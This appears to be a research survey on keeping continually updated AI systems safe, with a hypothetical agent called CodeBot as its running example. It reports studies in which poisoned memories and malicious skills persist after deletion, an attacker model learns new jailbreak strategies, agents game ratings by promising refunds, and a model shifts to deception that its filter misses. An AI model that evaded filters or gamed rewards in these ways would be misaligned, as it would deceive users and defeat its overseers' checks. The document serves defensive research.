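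Deleting a record does not remove what the agent has already made from it. According to the survey, attackers in *SkillJack* (2026) poisoned the records an agent used to write its skills. Of the attacks that worked through those skills, 80 percent still worked after the researchers deleted the original records.

Agents can also keep copying harmful skills after the originals are removed. In *EVOMAL* (2026), another study in the survey, researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library, and agents imitated them when writing new ones. The researchers then removed all eight, but by the fifth round an agent based on Qwen3 still reproduced the malicious pattern in 68 percent of tasks, and one based on Gemma 4 did so in 29.4 percent. Two other models returned to normal immediately, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

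Warning agents as they wrote new skills worked better than cleaning up afterwards. Across the six main models, the warning cut the copying rate from 20.3–41.8 percent to at most 1.8 percent. It also made the agents copy harmless code less often, by up to 11.7 percentage points.

Deletion would work better if the system recorded the source of every note, skill and script. When the developer removed a false note, software could find everything derived from it. But an agent may merge several notes into one summary, or rewrite a skill under a new name, and lose the link to the source. The survey therefore recommends that developers describe as repaired only the derived entries they have found and tested.

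A record of sources cannot reverse what the agent has already done. Deleting the false lesson from CodeBot's memory would not put the certificate check back into the payment service. If another agent later used that service's code as an example, it could learn to skip the check, and the code would look like a trustworthy source.

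## Which training methods preserve safety while a model learns?

A developer who wants to keep updating CodeBot's weights can change the training so that each update weakens refusals less. The best-supported method is replay, which mixes stored safety examples into the new data. In several tests on small models, it kept the attack success rate below 8 percent. But some forms of replay also made models refuse many harmless requests. The main comparisons cover at most four updates in a row, whereas a product on Cursor's five-hour cycle could be updated more than 30 times in a week.

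### Four ways to protect an update

The simplest form of replay adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_new + β × L_stored

L_stored is the model's error on the stored examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and β sets how much that error counts. A variant called dark experience replay (DER) stores the safe model's logits as well, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Training then keeps the new model's logits f_θ(x) on a stored example x close to the old logits z:

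L = L_new + α × ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

The first form teaches the stored answers. DER holds the model to its earlier behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored examples during the update. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered before:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i in the safe model, θ_i is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the earlier behaviour depends on that weight. If λ is 1, moving a weight 0.5 away from θ*_i adds a penalty of 0.5 when F_i is 4, but only 0.00125 when F_i is 0.01.

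Gradient projection changes the step instead of the loss. In a method called A-GEM, the developer calculates g_safe from stored safety examples and checks its dot product with g_new. If the product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) × g_safe

In the earlier example with two weights, g_safe is (1, 2) and g_new is (3, −2). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of g_safe is 5, so the method adds a fifth of g_safe to g_new to get (3.2, −1.6). The dot product of this adjusted gradient and g_safe is 0, so a small step no longer raises the safety loss. At η = 0.1, the estimated improvement on the new task falls only from 1.30 to 1.28.

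In practice, projection can remove more of the new task's improvement than it does in this example. The share lost equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is only 1.5 percent here because the gradients are nearly at right angles. If g_new were (1, −3), the projected gradient would be (2, −1), and the new task would lose half its improvement. Some methods also remove many directions at once, which can increase the share lost. And if CodeBot's new task is to answer more questions about security, learning it may require the change that projection prevents.

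Adapter and merging methods limit where or how far the weights move. An ordinary LoRA adapter restricts an update to a few directions, but nothing keeps those directions away from refusals. Safe LoRA adds a check. For each grid of weights, it takes the difference V between the safety-trained model and the version before that training. If the adapter's change ΔW points too far away from V, the method replaces ΔW with

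V Vᵀ ΔW / ‖V‖

which keeps mainly the part that fits the safety training.

MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the distance from the original value after safety training with the distance after the new task, and keeps the larger change. If a weight was 0.03 from its original value after safety training but only 0.01 from it after the new task, MagMax would use the 0.03 change, multiplied by a scaling factor.

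Limiting how far training moves a model's weights makes sense if the model still refuses harmful requests throughout a region around the safe weights. Bach and colleagues describe earlier evidence for such a region, called a safety basin, but safety collapses abruptly beyond its edge. Limiting the size of each update therefore isn't enough if many small updates can add up to a large one.

### The Unforgotten Safety experiments

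In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum and colleagues compared all four families. They took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and trained it on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then trained a LoRA adapter on one of three tasks: 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python programming exercises.

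The methods that used stored safety examples had one for every 20 task examples. Refresh learning is a form of replay that makes the model unlearn slightly before each training step. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the method from the image experiments, here trains the model to match the safe model's internal activity on the new data rather than its outputs. Each cell gives the ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, then task accuracy.

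| Harmless task data | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
| A-GEM (projection) | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
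| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

The three methods with stored safety examples kept the ASR below 2 percent on every task. A-GEM arguably had the best balance on harmless data, losing 2.2 points of accuracy on maths and none on the other two tasks. Refresh learning had the lowest ASRs but lost 8.1 points on film reviews. EWC left an ASR of 44.8 percent after the maths training and cut accuracy on code by more than half.

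The researchers then replaced a tenth of the task data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They compared the three methods that had the steadiest results with three existing defences: SafeInstr, Lisa and Safe LoRA. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the task data, while Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on task data, and keeps the weights from moving far.

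| 10% harmful data | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% / 22.4% | 78.3% / 94.5% | 86.9% / 20.1% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 21.4% | 6.4% / 94.7% | 7.2% / 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% / 95.1% | 1.2% / 17.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4% / 23.0% | 72.4% / 94.7% | 35.5% / 18.3% |
| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 94.3% | 1.7% / 19.5% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% / 20.6% | 15.0% / 94.6% | 6.8% / 17.7% |
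| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.3% |

A-GEM was much less effective here, probably because examples of harmful compliance directly oppose the safety examples. Alssum and colleagues chose DER as the best method overall for its consistency, although it did not have the lowest ASR on any of the three tasks. When they raised the share of harmful data in the maths training to 30 percent, the ASR was 4.8 percent with DER, 7.1 percent with Lisa and 59.9 percent with LwF.

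DER also worked on two other models trained on maths problems with 10 percent harmful data mixed in. On Mistral-7B, its ASR was 7.1 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for Lisa and 12.5 percent for LwF. On Gemma-2B, Lisa had a lower ASR than DER (0.6 percent compared with 4.0 percent), but it cut maths accuracy from 30.4 to 21.0 percent, while DER slightly raised it. DER also worked with few stored examples. Reducing them from 250 to 50 raised Llama's ASR after the poisoned maths training only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent.

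Until someone repeats the experiment, these results are weak evidence that Learning without Forgetting (LwF) resists small amounts of harmful data. Its attack success rates are identical in the two tables for all three tasks, which is unlikely if the researchers trained on different data each time. On maths, the rate rises from 2.7 percent with 10 percent harmful data to 55.6 percent with 20 percent.

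### Does replay preserve safety or the old model?

*Unforgotten Safety* tested one update at a time. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) trained models on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. It used all six orders and mixed the same 500 stored examples into the 5,000 new ones for each task.

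They also separated two effects that earlier work had often combined. One version of replay trained the model to give the stored answers, DER trained it to match the original model's logits, and a third version did both. The table gives averages over three of the orders. "Harmless refused" is the share of requests the model refused in a difficult set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: harmless refused | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused |
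|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| DER | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

DER kept both models close to where they started, which was good for Llama's ASR but left Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. This helps explain why DER did so well in *Unforgotten Safety*, where the model had just received thorough safety training and had good behaviour to preserve. DER can stop an update from making a model less safe, but it probably won't repair a model that was already unsafe.

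Training on the stored answers made Mistral much safer but raised its refusals of difficult harmless requests from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. On an easier set of harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent with stored answers and to 10.5 percent with both kinds of replay, but were 4.5 percent with DER. But Alssum and colleagues found that, after training on poisoned data, their DER models refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless requests, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

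Task scores would not reveal this problem. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including ordinary fine-tuning. CodeBot could therefore pass all its programming tests and still refuse to answer a student who asks how password attacks work.

The mix of stored examples gives the developer some control over the trade-off between refusing harmless requests and resisting attacks. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reduced the share of harmful requests in Mistral's stored examples from 70 percent to 50 percent, its refusal rate on difficult harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, but its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points. They tested this in only two task orders, so the best mix is still unclear.

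Replay also made the order of tasks matter less, which would help a system that learns from its users. With ordinary fine-tuning, science questions raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4 percent when they came first, but its ASR averaged 47.7 percent when they came last. With both kinds of replay, the final ASR was between 0.8 and 2.1 percent in all six orders.

### Do the defences last?

Three tasks are still very few. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests longer training on the same data instead, comparing several defences after 5 and 20 passes through a dataset. One of them, DeepAlign, builds on the finding that safety training mainly affects the first tokens of an answer. The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate was 1.5 percent before fine-tuning.

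| Defence | 100 harmful examples, 5 → 20 passes | Maths problems, 5 → 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% → 100% | 7.6% → 14.5% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 25.4% → 64.7% | 4.5% → 13.5% |
| Lisa | 12.0% → 55.8% | 4.2% → 11.9% |
| DeepAlign | 4.6% → 26.4% | 2.9% → 7.3% |

All the defences weakened with more training. After 20 passes through harmless maths problems, mixing in safety examples had almost no benefit. This suggests that one short update is not enough to judge a defence, although many passes over one dataset are not the same as many updates on new data.

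Zhang and colleagues propose safety-preserving fine-tuning, which uses gradient projection. It calculates the safety gradient from a single example and, when that gradient conflicts with the new task, removes about ten safety directions from the update to each weight matrix. Removing so few can work because safety gradients are unusually concentrated. In the three models tested, ten directions contained 85 to 90 percent of the safety gradient's strength, compared with 32 to 48 percent for maths or code gradients.

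After five passes through the harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 1.9 percent with this method and 95.5 percent without it. After training on maths problems with the method, the attack success rate was zero and accuracy was 84.7 percent, compared with 84.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers report that the method holds up under longer training.

This is much better than A-GEM's result on poisoned data, even though both methods use projection. A-GEM may do worse because it removes only one direction at a time. The starting models and training settings also differed, so comparing the two papers can't establish the cause.

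Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested *SafeAnchor*, which combines several methods, on updates about medicine, law and code. It finds directions in the adapter that affect safety, removes them from most updates and recalculates them after each subject. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to 500 safety examples. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5 percent, it trains the model for another 200 steps with safety examples included. It needed this extra training only 3 times in 15 updates.

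Ordinary training on the three subjects lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's combined safety score from 91.4 to 43.6. The model scored 52.1 with EWC, 61.3 with Safe LoRA, 64.8 when safety examples made up 10 percent of the data, and 67.4 with another projection method. SafeAnchor had the highest safety score of these methods, at 85.2. The model's average score on the three subjects was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with ordinary training.

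The ranking is plausible, but the scores are harder to trust. The combined score averages the results for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. The original model's 91.4 would require at least 74 percent on truthfulness, even with perfect results on the other two tests. That truthfulness score is surprisingly high for a model of its size and age.

These studies do not test the hardest conditions for a deployed system. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested models with up to 9 billion weights, using fixed harmful requests, so an attacker could not adapt to the defence. They name longer sequences, larger models and adaptive attacks as open questions.

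### How each method can fail

Replay depends on which examples are stored. Safety examples that CodeBot's developer collected in January will not cover a kind of attack software that first appears in June. Such a gap can be serious, as it was in Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment. Similarly, if the developer decides that CodeBot should refuse something it used to answer, the old logits that DER stores will pull it back towards answering.

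A developer could keep the store current by adding examples from recent conversations, but attackers could then try to poison it. In *Unforgotten Safety*, the provider controlled the store, and only the user's data contained harmful examples. If 25 of 500 stored examples were poisoned, and CodeBot trained on the whole store once in each of 100 updates, it would train on poisoned examples 2,500 times, so the training meant to prevent forgetting would also preserve the attack.

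Checking each new example before storing it would help, though some harmful content is hard to filter out. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes attacks that place such content inside an otherwise harmless example, which makes it harder to isolate than a separate harmful example.

EWC can penalize a harmless update as heavily as a damaging one because it considers each weight separately. Suppose refusals depend only on the sum of two weights, a and b, and the safety loss is 5(a + b)², with both weights starting at 0. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the safety loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 20. If F is 10 for each weight and λ is 1, EWC gives both changes the same penalty of 10.

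F can also be too small. It is computed from squared gradients, which are close to zero when a model already refuses with high confidence, so EWC may barely protect the weights behind those refusals. These faults could explain why EWC reduced accuracy on code so much and still failed to protect refusals after training on maths, but Alssum and colleagues did not test the cause. Bach and colleagues' mixed results for EWC on Llama also suggest that it is a poor choice for preserving safety.

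Gradient projection needs a good estimate of g_safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the main directions from one example overlapped with those from a full batch by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with an overlap that high, the method can miss a conflict. In the two-weight example, an estimate of (1, 1) overlaps with the true g_safe of (1, 2) by 0.9 on the same scale. The estimate's product with g_new is +1, so the method finds no conflict and leaves the step unchanged. The safety loss then rises by about 0.1, as it would without protection.

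The researchers also give a limit on how much the safety loss can rise at each step. The limit depends on the loss's curvature and the step size, but it doesn't account for error in the estimate of g_safe. A single example about bypassing safety checks, like the one they used, might also be a poor guide to refusals in medicine or finance. A developer could estimate g_safe from a varied set of examples and recalculate it as the model changes, but this would take more computation.

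Preserving an internal direction doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either, so developers can't rely on that measure alone to choose the safer model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in each model's activations that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, DER kept this direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original), but the ASR was 46.7 percent. The ASR was only 1.0 percent with replay of stored answers, which changed the direction much more (0.718).

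Safe LoRA's results depend heavily on its threshold, which determines how much of an adapter it changes. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, one setting cut Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 38.3 to 20.3 percent but raised refusals of difficult harmless requests from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. The same setting left Mistral's ASR slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. In a separate test on Mistral, changing the threshold lowered the ASR from 77.5 to 50.4 percent, close to the original model's 52.1 percent. A developer would therefore have to tune the threshold for each model.

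Such differences are easy to miss because researchers usually test a defence alone and sum up its performance in one number, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out. A low attack success rate, for example, doesn't show whether the model refuses too often.

### Training against new attacks

The methods so far try to keep old refusals, but attackers also invent new ways around them. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) kept training a defender model against an attacker model that was also learning. The defender started as a model hardened with circuit breaking. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten research papers on attacks.

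In each round, the attacker first analyzed its failed attacks, tried new strategies against the fixed defender and trained on the ones that worked. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks, and included 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. To avoid forgetting, they started this training from the original defender each time instead of the latest one.

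Progress was measured on 100 harmful goals that were kept out of training. The attacker had eight attempts at each goal and needed only one success. A dash marks a pairing with no reported result.

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | — | — |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | — |
| After round 2 | — | 9% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues' main claim is that the attack success rate fell from 73 to 7 percent, but these two figures come from different attackers as well as different defenders. The middle row gives the clearest evidence, because the attacker stayed the same and its success rate fell from 73 to 4 percent after one round of defence. The second round achieved much less, lowering the rate from 9 to 7 percent, a difference of two goals out of 100.

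The attacker's success rate against another hardened model, which the researchers never updated, rose from 39 to 57 to 60 percent over the two rounds, so it had not simply become weaker. Fictional scenarios and role-playing fell from about a quarter of its successful strategies in the first round to less than 5 percent in the second, while abstract technical language and indirect questions became more common.

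The defender was less well protected against attacks from outside the experiment. One adaptive attack succeeded every time against the original defender, 96 percent of the time after the first round and 38 percent after the second. These rates may be too high, because the simple rule used to score answers counted every one from the original defender as a failure, while a language-model judge rated most of them safe. But they show that one round against a strong attacker may give little protection against a different one.

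The training also had a mixed effect on other abilities. The average over 11 tests hardly changed, but accuracy on school maths fell from 75.4 to 68.5 percent and the instruction-following score fell from 60.1 to 54.1 percent, while one of two coding scores rose. Gradient projection might reduce such losses if developers used it instead to protect a model's general abilities while the model learns to be safe. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) tests this idea.

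Lifelong safety training could complement replay by supplying new examples for the store. But the experiment lasted only two rounds, and the defender did not learn any new tasks between them. Restarting from the original model would also erase everything CodeBot had learned from its users. The developer would have to repeat that learning after each round of defence, or train the current version instead and risk it losing the earlier defences.

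## Can a safety constraint be guaranteed across updates?

Replay and gradient projection make it less likely that an update will weaken CodeBot's refusals, but they don't rule it out. A developer who wants to promise more could be making any of three different claims:

- After the latest update, CodeBot refused all 200 harmful requests in a test.
- No update that keeps CodeBot's weights inside a stated region can push its score on a stated task below a stated level.
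- CodeBot cannot publish code without a person's approval, whatever it has learned.

The test result covers one version and a sample of requests. If the model refuses all 200 test requests, its failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The claim about a region also covers future updates, including those trained on an attacker's data, but only for the property the developer wrote down. The approval rule doesn't depend on the weights, but it controls only one kind of action.

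### Certifying a region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to support the claim about a region. The developer first chooses a property φ to measure on each example, with lower values being better. In the experiments, it is the error rate on a task the model has already learned. The developer also sets a limit δ. An update method M is safe if, for every possible set of new data D′,

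E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here θ is the current weights, and E is the average over the old task's inputs x and correct answers y. A model that already meets the limit would keep meeting it if its weights never changed, so the aim is to find a safe region that leaves as much room for learning as possible.

The researchers use a box, which gives each weight its own lowest and highest allowed value. They check a box with interval bound propagation, which passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to bound the worst result that any weights in the box could produce. They then enlarge the box as far as they can while the worst case stays within δ.

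For example, suppose a filter has two weights, a = 1 and b = −0.5, and blocks a certain request when 2a + b is positive. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible value of 2a + b is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, so every filter within these limits blocks the request. If each weight may move by up to 0.5, 2a + b can reach 0 and the guarantee fails.

The developer can then train on any data with any method, as long as a final step, called projection, moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value. If an update changed the filter's weights to a = −0.2 and b = −0.3, the value would be −0.7 and the request would get through. With the 0.4 box, projection raises a to 0.6 and leaves b unchanged, so the value is 0.9 and the filter still blocks the request.

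If the model learns several tasks in sequence, each gets its own box, and later updates must stay where all the boxes overlap, a region that can shrink but never grow as tasks are added. The developer also needs a margin for error because only a limited number of examples are checked. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95 percent confidence, the worst-case error rate on those examples must be at least about 3.9 percentage points below δ.

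The experiments were small. On handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. On photos, they used a larger network, ResNet18, but updated and certified only its final classifier. For hate speech and review sentiment, they froze several language models and certified a single layer that classified the models' outputs. Measured accuracy was often similar to that of standard methods such as EWC, but the guaranteed minimum could be much lower.

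Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The larger drawback was that the model could learn less afterward. In one digit test, accuracy on the second task was only 20 percent when the researchers chose the region without knowing what that task would be. It rose to 73 percent when they used some of the second task's data to decide which weights to leave free, but a deployed system rarely has data from future tasks in advance.

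The bounds also loosen as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. The researchers say the method could in principle apply to any model, but they have not certified updates to the main weights of a language model. The method may be useful sooner for safety filters, since a hate-speech classifier on top of a frozen model is already one.

### What does the certificate leave out?

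The most serious gap in a safety guarantee is harm that nobody specified. CodeBot could be certified to refuse to write malware and still become dishonest or leave security holes in honest users' code. Emergent misalignment is hard to cover because it appears in areas that the developer had no reason to specify.

The certificate also covers only inputs like those in the certified data. If that data contained only plain requests in English, the certificate would not cover requests in another language or inside a role-play, and attackers look for such gaps. Even within the certified data, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. If δ allows 5 percent errors and 5 percent of the requests are about explosives, CodeBot could answer every request about explosives and still meet the limit.

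Changes outside the weights can also create new kinds of input. Shao and colleagues' programming agent refused far fewer malicious requests after its memory changed, even though its weights stayed the same and so would have remained inside any certified region.

A refusal is also harder to specify than the correct label for a digit, because a harmful answer can take countless forms. φ would probably need another model to judge the text, and the guarantee would then depend on that model's judgments being correct. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) addresses refusals more directly by penalising changes to a circuit, a part of the network that appears to control them. If the penalty term stays below ε, the average probability of a refusal on a set of harmful requests changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. The proof depends on several assumptions, and only experiments can show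 whether the circuit controls refusals.

### Protected abilities and safeguards that resist training

An earlier approach put the requirement into training itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, define model developmental safety as the requirement that a new model be no worse than the old one on any protected task. Training minimises the loss on the new task subject to

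L_k(w_new) − L_k(w_old) ≤ 0 for every protected task k

Protecting each task separately is stricter than protecting the average, because a large gain on one task cannot make up for a small loss on another. The algorithm adds a penalty only when a protected task gets worse, and the penalty grows with the square of the loss. In the researchers' tests, giving all the protected tasks more weight in training did not preserve every task, even when the weight was large, and too large a weight stopped the model from learning the new task.

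They applied the method to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one experiment, they tried to improve its recognition of fog in driving images without making it worse at recognizing other kinds of weather. In another, they tried to improve its recognition of dressing rooms without making it worse at recognizing 364 other types of scene.

The word "guaranteed" in the title needs qualification, because the developer can check the constraints only on a sample. With 364 protected tasks and 3,000 examples of each, the paper's formula allows for an error of about 8 points from chance alone at 95 percent confidence, and a further term for the model's complexity adds to that. Li and colleagues distinguish their concept from AI safety in general, though they note that it could apply to safety features a model already has. Unlike a certified region, the guarantee does not cover the next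 update, which has to meet the constraints again.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand later training by someone else. One such method, representation noising, aims to remove the information in a model's internal activity that harmful fine-tuning would use. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, several defences of this type failed against more sophisticated attackers. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, later training also quickly undid circuit breaking.

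These defences are hard to verify because a researcher can test only some combinations of data, step size and training length, and an attacker can choose others. Filtering dangerous facts out of pretraining data lasts longer, but it cannot prevent a change in the model's character. Resistance to training would be a useful extra layer for a developer who controls the updates, but there is no evidence that it could replace checks on each update.

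### Constraints outside the learner

A guarantee that holds "whatever the model has learned" requires a control that the model cannot change. If CodeBot has no password for the payment server, no update to its weights will give it one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists similar controls, including approved tools, restricted network access, spending limits, required approvals and logs that nobody can alter. An update that fails one of these checks is rejected, however well the updated model does its tasks.

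Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend separating the ability to write text from the authority to act. A customer service assistant could draft a message about a refund but would need a separate check to issue one. This would have limited the damage in Shao and colleagues' simulation, where an agent learned that refunds earned good ratings. The agent might still have promised refunds, but it could not have paid them without passing the check.

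Permissions are less useful when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon. A developer can check such text with fixed rules or a separate frozen classifier, which updates to CodeBot cannot change. But a classifier can be wrong, so Lonkar argues that it should not be the only safeguard where a violation would be unacceptable.

A learner can also adapt to a frozen filter if the filter affects its reward. Suppose users give 1 point for each harmful answer that reaches them, while refusals and blocked answers earn 0. The filter blocks every openly harmful answer but only 80 percent of those written in obscure technical language. Openly harmful answers then earn 0, while those in technical language earn 0.2 on average, so training favours the technical language. The filter would still get the same score on its original test set, because neither has changed.

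Nobody appears to have measured this effect with a frozen safety filter on a deployed learner. The closest evidence is Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, where the model switched to a form of deception that the training-data filter missed. Using the filter's score as a reward would cause the problem more directly, because training would reinforce answers that score well whether or not they are safe.

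A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the filter's decisions out of the reward, penalising attempts that the filter blocks, and having people check a random sample of the answers it allows. Lonkar recommends measuring an automatic evaluator against a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of human judges, for each new candidate. An earlier measurement may no longer apply if the update has changed how the model writes.

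Lonkar tested this idea in a simulation with no real agent. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator scored them 0.25 too high, so they looked like improvements of 0.15. A gate that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates. A gate that corrected for the evaluator's error accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 examples per check it accepted only 66 percent of the useful ones.

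### How an update gate works

An update gate keeps the current version in service until a new one has earned its place. For CodeBot, it could work as follows:

1. **Record the data.** The developer stores the new examples, their sources, the training settings and the version that the update starts from. Screening can remove suspicious messages at this point.
2. **Train a candidate.** Training changes a copy of CodeBot, which the developer then freezes. Users continue with the current version.
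3. **Run safety tests.** The candidate faces a fixed set of tests that stays the same across updates, and fresh tests that nobody used in training it. It also has to pass the checks on permissions.
4. **Release it to a few users.** The candidate gets limited traffic and limited tools, an arrangement known as a canary release. It must not learn during this trial, or the developer would be monitoring a different system from the one that passed the tests.
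5. **Monitor it.** The developer watches for unsafe answers, tool errors and complaints, using limits set beforehand.
6. **Restore the old version if needed.** If the candidate crosses a limit, the previous version returns to service.

Some of this already exists in working software. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a model with 4 billion weights that trains on tasks it proposes itself. To pass, a candidate version must improve on the current one, and its accuracy may not fall more than 5 points on the test set of any earlier release. A skipped check counts as a failure. Cursor's tests before each Composer release are a narrower example.

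A short trial with few users will usually miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. A backdoor may never appear if nobody in the trial uses its trigger.

Restoring the previous version also works only if that version is sound. If poisoned examples entered CodeBot's training 40 updates ago, the developer has to restore a version from before then, remove the bad examples and repeat the later training. This requires the records from step 1. The developer also needs a saved copy of the memory, because old weights combined with new notes can behave differently from the old system. Lonkar points out that restoring a configuration, like deleting a bad memory, cannot reverse actions already taken in the outside world.

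### How small changes add up

Suppose CodeBot initially gives unsafe answers to 1 percent of a fixed set of harmful requests. Its gate rejects any update that raises this rate by more than 0.1 percentage points compared with the previous version. Each update raises it by 0.05 points, so every update passes. After 100 updates, the rate is

1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 percent

After 100 updates that each add 0.05 points, the total increase is 5 points, 50 times the 0.1-point limit for a single update. With an update every five hours, this would take about three weeks. If the gate instead compared each candidate with the original version, the first two updates would pass, with total increases of 0.05 and 0.10 points, and the third would fail at 0.15.

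Statisticians call this problem bio-creep in drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each "not much worse" than the last, can end with one that is no better than a placebo. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in medical software that changes after approval. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules that did not control the errors from repeated testing. Rules that controlled these errors reduced bio-creep while still approving most of the useful changes.

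Comparing an update only with the original version can also miss a decline in safety. If later training cut CodeBot's unsafe answers from 1 to 0.2 percent, an update that returned them to 1 percent would pass. A gate should compare each candidate with both the original and the current version. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring drift between consecutive versions as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. A developer would also have to calculate this share against the original.

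Tests must also be large enough to detect such small changes. In a set of 200 requests, one extra unsafe answer raises the rate by 0.5 points, ten times the change in the example. If about 1 percent of answers are unsafe, a developer would need roughly 54,000 requests for each version to get a margin of error of 0.1 points. Giving both versions the same requests can reduce this number, because their answers will often agree.

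When there are too few tests, the choice of release rule matters a great deal. A gate can release an update unless the tests detect harm, or only if they show that any harm is within the limit. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared these rules in a simulation with 32 groups of 512 examples, where results for one group had become slightly worse than allowed. The first rule released the update in 99.7 percent of trials, and the second in 2.6 percent. However, in the paper's tests on real images of digits, the stricter rule kept the old model every time because there was not enough data to approve a new one.

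Repeated testing makes the requirement stricter still, because the more candidates are tested, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by chance. Lonkar's gate divides a total error budget among all updates, giving each a smaller share than the last. Under that rule, the hundredth update needs about three times as many test examples as the first.

The original version may become a poor standard, for example because the developer has deliberately changed what CodeBot should refuse. Lonkar allows a new reference version to replace it, but only after comparing the two directly. The loss permitted at each replacement is added to the total. If the developer replaced the reference once a month and allowed 0.1 points each time, plus 0.1 points for the current version, the maximum drift after a year would be 1.3 points. This total holds only if every comparison uses the same measure and the same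 kinds of request, so a developer who changed the definition of an unsafe answer would have to start a new count.

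## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

An update gate helps CodeBot's developer decide whether to release a new version. People outside the company, such as a regulator or a bank that wants to use CodeBot, usually have only a test report, which describes one version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a government institute that tests and reports on model M. If the model learns after release, users get M′, then M″, and the institute's findings gradually stop applying.

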